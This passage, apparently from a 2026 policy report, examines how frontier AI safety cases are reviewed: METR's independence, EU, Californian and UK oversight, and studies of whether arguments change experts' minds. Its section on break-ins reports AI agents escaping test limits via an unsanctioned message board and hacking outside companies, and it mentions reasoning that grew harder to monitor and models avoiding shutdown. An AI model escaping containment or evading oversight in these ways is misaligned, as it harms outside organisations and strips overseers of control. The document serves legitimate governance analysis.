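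The sharpest criticism of METR's independence is by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, whose answer is no. Gyges wrote in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges makes four objections:

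- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding also has indirect links to investors in Anthropic.
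- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

The fourth objection is the strongest because it would apply to any reviewer, however honest. The first is also serious, and one of the connections is visible in the documents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of Anthropic's pilot report, once headed the foundation that funded the organization METR split off from. The funding objection is partly speculative, since Gyges suspects that a $10 million grant reached METR through an intermediary by tacit agreement but admits having no proof. The objection about size may become less important, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But money won't quickly produce experienced reviewers with no friends at the companies, because so few exist.

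Gyges also dismisses METR's value more than the evidence supports. Although it has no legal power, METR found a miscounted survey answer, disputed Anthropic's position on its own threshold and got the company to revise a report. This work was useful, though METR can do much less than a bank supervisor.

Anthropic went ahead with embedding METR staff in October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before the company announced its new terms for evaluators, and did not have the access those terms described. Embedded reviewers should be able to see problems in time to act on them, which would answer part of the safety engineers' complaint. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions and want to keep their goodwill. The experiments on auditors with clients suggest that honest people do not notice this happening to them, so someone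 outside the arrangement would have to check the embedded reviewers' work.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing evidence so that outsiders can form their own views from a reviewer's report. Cotra writes in a personal capacity but refers to METR's work as her own. Outsiders would still have to trust that the reviewer was not lying, but not its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If reviewers had to show their evidence and methods, other scientists could tell which ones were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Companies could also learn from one another's safety practices, which they rarely share in private for legal and social reasons.

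Cotra doubts that reviewers should spend most of their effort checking safety cases. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should investigate the main questions about risk themselves. METR's record gives her some support, since its own tests persuaded it more in May than anything in Anthropic's report did. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough, which requires connecting the evidence to a claim about the model. The DeepMind reviewers could identify the weakest step in the argument because DeepMind had stated each step.

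Publication also has a drawback that Cotra acknowledges only in part. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted in November that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. Brinsa reports that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. If the details would speed up a race that worries both organizations, publishing them could increase the risk that the review was meant to measure. But the explanation is convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing the details. A second group of reviewers, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could read the redacted evidence in confidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary.

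## What regulators require and what has moved them

METR can criticize a developer's reasoning but has no legal power to make the developer change anything. Some governments now have that power. But we can't reliably infer what would convince officials from what their government may demand, and their own explanations of what convinced them may leave out the event or conversation that changed their minds.

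### What developers have to justify

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm must test the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, they must justify their decision to go ahead with the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the AI Office should receive something close to a safety case.

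The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to request documents, examine models, require developers to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert, and a company that builds on a model can complain about the developer, but the AI Office decides how to respond.

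Developers still have a lot of freedom to decide how good their justification needs to be. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling. This was the cautious choice, because a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a less capable, safer-looking model from the same transcripts. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could not settle whether that risk was acceptable.

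Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to have every developer state and explain its choice at each one. Regulators could then compare developers and see which are unusual, but they would need enough staff to do it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

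California relies more on disclosure. Under Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they say about them. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that ignores its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but a developer that honestly publishes a weak argument has probably not broken the law.

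New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The US federal government has a voluntary agreement instead. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)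 had already objected that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. The government's own testing center may not be able to provide an independent check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has staff who report to the White House.

No regulator appears to have formally rejected a frontier developer's safety argument. The AI Office has come closest. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office demanded information from both companies about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered left out too much, but it did not judge their arguments wrong. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026)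 reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while a developer may be testing an unreleased model.

The US also restricted some advanced models in mid-2026. British lawmakers took this as a sign that even allies could cut the UK off from important technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). The article does not suggest that US officials had assessed a safety case and found it inadequate.

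The lack of rejections is weak evidence that developers' arguments are good. By early December the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and California does not approve or refuse safety arguments.

### What officials say they want

Officials' requests are more informative than their descriptions of what convinces them, which are often too general to dispute. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that in September the UK government promised to keep policy decisions "grounded in the evidence". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was more specific. She said that the AI Office's requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A developer cannot answer such questions about safeguards and outside checks with its own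 capability scores.

The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles on November 30: people must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI should do good. He suggested that the experts might work inside AI laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI had just written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI was applying the convention in safety engineering that developers must show their methods will work.

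The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked for much the same two weeks earlier, in more detail. On October 13 it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and government officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers therefore had specific criticisms to answer in public, as in an adversarial review, although members of Parliament cannot examine test records in one hearing.

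The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18. Its summary refers to incidents only in general terms: AI agents had "broken out of test environments", accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The report also cites the head of MI5, who had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, new methods of attack and biological weapons. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and five of them bear directly on safety arguments:

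- Nobody has defined which harms and how much risk are acceptable.
- AISI has no legal right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before a release.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a release.

The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, so that scrutiny starts before a model is finished. It points out that AISI depends on developers' cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will get early access or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about safety. Anthropic, for example, had recently released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

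The first gap is the most important for judging safety arguments. An independent verifier can check whether a developer's claim is true, but cannot say whether the model is safe enough until somebody sets a limit. The committee wants the government to set it and to answer to Parliament for it. That would take the decision away from developers, who now choose both the limit and the evidence that they have met it.

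So far this is only advice. In a letter of September 23, before the inquiry opened, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not promise a new law.

### Regulators that can refuse

Regulators in older industries can refuse a safety case, but their records can be hard to interpret. The UK's nuclear regulator assesses reactor designs before anyone builds them. It began with four designs in 2007, and two dropped out early. In December 2011 it gave interim approval to the other two, the EPR with 31 unresolved issues and the AP1000 with 51. The EPR received full approval a year later. The AP1000 did not receive it until 2017, partly because its maker stopped work on the assessment for several years.

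The regulator never issued a final refusal, but its objections changed the designs. In 2009 it objected that the EPR's ordinary control systems and its safety systems were not independent enough, so one fault might affect both. The companies behind the EPR added a backup system that does not use computers. The number of substantial changes such a regulator obtains may be the best measure of it, since applicants who expect a refusal usually revise the design or withdraw.

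Offshore oil and gas companies in the UK need the regulator to accept their safety case before they can operate an installation. Regular figures on refusals are hard to find, probably because inspectors raise problems and companies revise the document until it passes.

The Building Safety Regulator, which checks plans for high-rise residential buildings in England, has a much harsher record. Builders have needed its approval before starting work since October 2023. By March 2025 it had approved 338 of 2,108 applications, or 16 percent, according to figures reported at the time. Many of the remaining applications were still pending, had been withdrawn, or lacked required documents, so the regulator did not refuse all of them.

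The building regulator said many applications failed to explain how the building would meet basic fire and structural requirements. Builders complained of long delays, unclear guidance and inconsistent decisions. Both may have been right. If a regulator starts reviewing frontier safety cases without first describing an acceptable one, it can expect the same dispute, and its refusal rate will be a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

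### Trials with officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, that directly tested whether officials act on evidence. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In the second, the researchers invited some mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning about the research made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

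That is a substantial effect for a short session, but the letters were cheap and raised money, and few people had a reason to oppose them. Restricting a frontier model would be expensive, its benefits would be hard to see, and rich companies might oppose the restriction.

A US study is less encouraging. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 cities that had run 73 randomized trials of changes to their letters and other messages. The cities adopted the tested change after only 27 percent of the trials, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Whether the city was already sending the message mattered most. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes to existing messages but only 12 percent of the new messages. If regulators are similar, a good safety argument will have more effect where a procedure for using it already exists,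 such as the EU's model reports.

Officials may also respond more to some findings than to others. In *How Do Policy-Makers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a program than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A regulator with the same habits would be too easily reassured by a successful test with a small sample. (The Danish experiments described earlier found that politicians' attitudes distort how they interpret figures, too.)

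Very little of this research concerns AI. In the most relevant experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy organization to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails contained expert information about AI and others told a story. The stories were about as effective as the expert information at getting legislators to open the organization's materials. The experiment measured attention, so it cannot show whether either kind of email changed a vote, or whether legislators could tell a good argument from a bad one. No published trial seems to have given regulators sound and unsound safety cases and compared their decisions.

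### Break-ins, warnings and official action

Perhaps arguments hardly matter, and regulators act only when something goes wrong, as it did several times in 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found the break-ins by Claude models described earlier. It had told those models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Models from Meta and Google also hacked other companies, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

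Officials and politicians took several steps in the following months, and gave different reasons for them.

| Step | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| September: the chair of the Commons science committee asks whether voluntary commitments are enough | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September: Darren Jones, formerly a senior minister, calls for an international treaty | Warnings from Anthropic researchers |
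| October: the European Commission reveals its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Break-ins; insufficient documents |
| October: the Commons business committee opens its inquiry | Whistleblowers, resignations, warnings from security officials |
| November: Burnham sets out his four principles | AISI's letter, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, talks with AI companies |

Only two of the five steps were explicitly responses to the break-ins. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee chair begins with the Hugging Face incident and asks what the government has concluded from it. The treaty proposal instead followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and a statement by a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns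 AI could 'kill all humans'* adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low.

Burnham's explanation is the most detailed. He read out AISI's conclusion, which it called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also said that the UK's cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people in the laboratories had themselves called for intervention. So he was relying on an expert judgment, a trend in real attacks, and an admission by companies that had little commercial reason to make it. He did not mention in that answer the break-ins during tests.

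The UK's position had changed by then. In April, a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that rules for nearly all AI should apply where people use it. By November, the prime minister wanted independent experts to check developers' work. But the UK had also gained a new prime minister in July and was preparing to lead the G20 group of major economies, and AI had improved quickly, so nobody can tell from this sequence how much the break-ins contributed.

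Lawmakers acted before the break-ins, which suggests that incidents are not the only thing that moves them. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, including the power to withdraw a model, and California passed its law in 2025. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had gathered more than 100 UK parliamentarians behind a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 did help put general-purpose models into the EU's law, but as an impressive product rather than an accident.

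The history of safety cases suggests that incidents and arguments work together. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and the government made them compulsory in 1992. Nuclear plants and large chemical works on land already used a similar approach, so the inquiry had an established method to recommend. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, found that a disaster changes policy more readily when organized groups are prepared to use it. Such groups could use the Commons committee's list of gaps to press for policy changes after a worse AI incident.

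A regulator can reasonably give an incident more weight than an argument. A break-in during a test refutes a developer's claim that its tests are contained, and the regulator does not need to trust anyone's reasoning to see that. The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator that waits for incidents will also do badly with harms that arrive without smaller warnings first.

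To find out whether incidents really move regulators more, researchers need cases in which publicity varies for reasons unrelated to the danger. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the US was less likely to send relief if a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympics. A similar study could compare AI incidents that developers disclosed on quiet and busy news days. There are still far too few such incidents, but mandatory incident reports in California and the EU will gradually supply more.

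A trial with officials would be quicker. Researchers could randomly assign regulators' staff to read a safety case alone, with a critic's objection, or with an account of a recent break-in. Half the participants in each group would get a sound case and half an unsound one. The results would show whether reading about the break-in made participants better at spotting unsound cases or just more likely to reject any case.

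## What changes the minds of skeptical experts

No published study seems to have given skeptical experts a safety case and recorded whether it changed their minds. Researchers have instead tested arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. These studies apply only partly to safety cases, because an expert can worry about a catastrophe by 2100 and still accept that this year's model is safe to release. But the results do show that informed people usually don't change their views much when they argue with someone who disagrees.

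### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes 169 participants: 89 experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range predictions. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade one another with good arguments.

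They mostly failed to. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

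| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column is a likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the three ratios gives 17, which overstates the evidence because all three scores rose for much the same reason. The right figure is probably closer to the ratio from a single benchmark.

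This is a modest reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems would try to do and how people would respond. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, which included subjects other than AI.

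### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to forecast a greater than 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

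The study used "skeptics" to mean participants who doubted that AI was dangerous. A developer would find it hardest to convince the concerned participants with a safety case, because they doubted that AI was safe.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks, when each had to summarize the other's view, but their estimates barely changed.

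| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end.

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had responded better than they expected to GPT-4, which had just come out. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and the last gave no reason.

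Skeptics and concerned participants produced similar lists when the researchers asked for the best three arguments on each side, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Selection may explain part of it. The skeptics had already kept their estimates below 1 percent through a four-month tournament designed to persuade them, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped choose the concerned participants. More typical experts might be easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that in other fields, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

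The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. That helps explain why rapid benchmark progress does not persuade such skeptics, who already expected powerful AI but doubted that it would kill everyone so soon.

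They also reasoned differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five of each. If each thing that must go wrong has a 25 percent chance, the risk is

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. If each thing that must go right has a 95 percent chance, the risk is

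1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.23

or 23 percent. The numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' starting medians without anyone making an obviously unreasonable estimate. A safety case invites the same dispute, because a reader can ask either how many failures a disaster would require or how many safeguards have to hold.

One reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* sided with the skeptics, arguing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that one that fails to persuade people with good predictive records is probably not an exception. This is a fair point, but most of the evidence for those records comes from questions that resolve within two years. Nobody has shown that the same people are good at forecasting unprecedented events decades away.

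### What each side said would change its mind

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates. Participants then forecast the answers to the most promising ones, nearly all of which will be known by 2030. They also estimated the risk of catastrophe if the answer is yes, and the researchers used this to calculate the implied risk if the answer is no. The table gives group medians for eight of these questions.

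| Event by 2030 | Skeptics if yes | Skeptics if no | Concerned if yes | Concerned if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly model because it sought power | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% | 18% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election on its own | 1.0% | 0.10% | 20% | 21% |
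| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |
| Most people who have studied the question carefully agree on how, in principle, to make AI pursue what people want | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2% | 24% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, and theory explains why it never will | 0.10% | 0.10% | 8% | 24% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32% |
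| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.0% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |

Demonstrations matter most to people who doubt that AI is dangerous. A finding by METR would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the danger from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. People worried about AI respond more to an explanation of why it will behave safely. Several concerned participants said they were impressed by the theory behind the nonviolent model, because it would mean that researchers understood language models much better.

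The first row is discouraging for developers who rely on inability arguments. If evaluators looked for these abilities until the end of 2030 and never found them, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate only from 25 to 23 percent. A single model's failure on a set of tests should reassure such people even less about AI in general, though it could still convince them that that model is harmless.

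That first question was also the best one the project found for reducing disagreement. For a typical pair, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both pseudonyms), it works like this:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| They do not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

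Combining the two participants' forecasts gives a 22 percent chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, only 1 point smaller than before. If evaluators did find them, Blake and Yael would disagree more.

Both groups said they would respond to changes in their peers' views. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic's view would not change at all if the safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this deference to peers is probably not conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. However, Goldman advised novices to look for agreement among independent experts, whereas these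 participants gave the most weight to people who already thought as they did.

Some of the questions may already have answers. AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which the median skeptic had thought 20 percent likely and the median concerned participant 10 percent, but neither group had expected this to change much. The question about disabling a model is closer to the subject of safety cases. Its definition of seeking power includes hacking and getting around a developer's limits, and models did both during the testing incidents of 2026. The answer is yes if a developer tried to disable one of those models because of what it did. In that case, the median skeptic, who had thought this 5 percent likely, would by the group's own account now put the risk at about 0.2 percent.

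People are unreliable at predicting what would change their minds. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating incidents in which AI killed people would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent. When the group spent about an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than its estimate without any such incidents. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Concerned participants also often predicted that new policies would have little effect on their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments were responding. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

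### Which arguments people call convincing

Surveys can reach more people than an eight-week project, but they usually measure whether people like an argument. In a pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns randomly picked 28 machine-learning researchers who had papers at major conferences in 2021 and showed them introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred readings that were more technical, less philosophical and written for people like them. This is useful to someone writing a safety case, but the researchers could have liked a reading without believing its conclusion.

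Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI. Their answers formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off if it misbehaves, and another that saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

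Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Many knew little: 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But knowing the term correlated only weakly (0.23) with disagreeing that the risks are overstated, and people may read about safety because they are already worried. The adversarial collaboration also counts against Field's explanation, since its skeptics spent weeks learning the arguments and remained skeptical.

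Unlike most surveys, Field's tested whether reading an argument changed people's beliefs. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two were more dramatic warnings about technology, and one was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Readers rated Russell's passage most favorably, but no passage had a clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed never responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

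The research group AI Impacts tested a wider range of arguments, though on members of the American public. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists them, and *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results of four quick polls. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument, 15 percent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about people misusing or losing control of powerful technology were the most persuasive.

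The polls also included a decoy argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument for existential risk, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of that risk. Evidently, people's ratings of how compelling an argument is don't measure whether it changes their minds.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. As one reader pointed out, this was probably because people learned from it that experts put the risk at around 5 percent, and many of these people had started with higher estimates. Quoting experts can therefore lower concern in an audience that is more worried than the experts. Counterarguments also seem to have lowered estimates. In an early poll that listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised theirs. In two later polls without counterarguments, estimates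 rose overall.

Live events can have larger effects, at least on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
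| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Ten experts are also too few to show that experts respond differently. Even if they had been as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew a great deal, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that none of them would.

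The overall pattern is plausible, though, even if experts are open-minded. Someone who has heard an argument has already adjusted to it, so hearing it again should change little. To persuade well-informed skeptics, a developer has to offer them something new.

### Changes of position in 2026

Surveys taken before and after a single event miss slower changes. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. If the panel repeats enough questions, it could show which experts changed their minds after the events of 2026, and whether those who had doubted that AI was dangerous changed their views more than those who had doubted that it was safe.

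Published assessments of particular models give some idea of what persuades organizations. Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating in August and METR's reassuring conclusion about automated research in May both depended on records of what models had or had not done.

It is harder to tell what moved individual researchers. Several safety staff left AI companies in 2026 and warned the public about the risks, but some may have held the same views for years and only lost confidence in their employer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is a clearer example. In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been impressed by what the latest language models could do.

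Public statements probably overrepresent experts who have become more worried. A researcher who becomes alarmed has a reason to resign, sign a letter or talk to a journalist, while one who gradually becomes less worried can keep working without anyone outside the company hearing about it.
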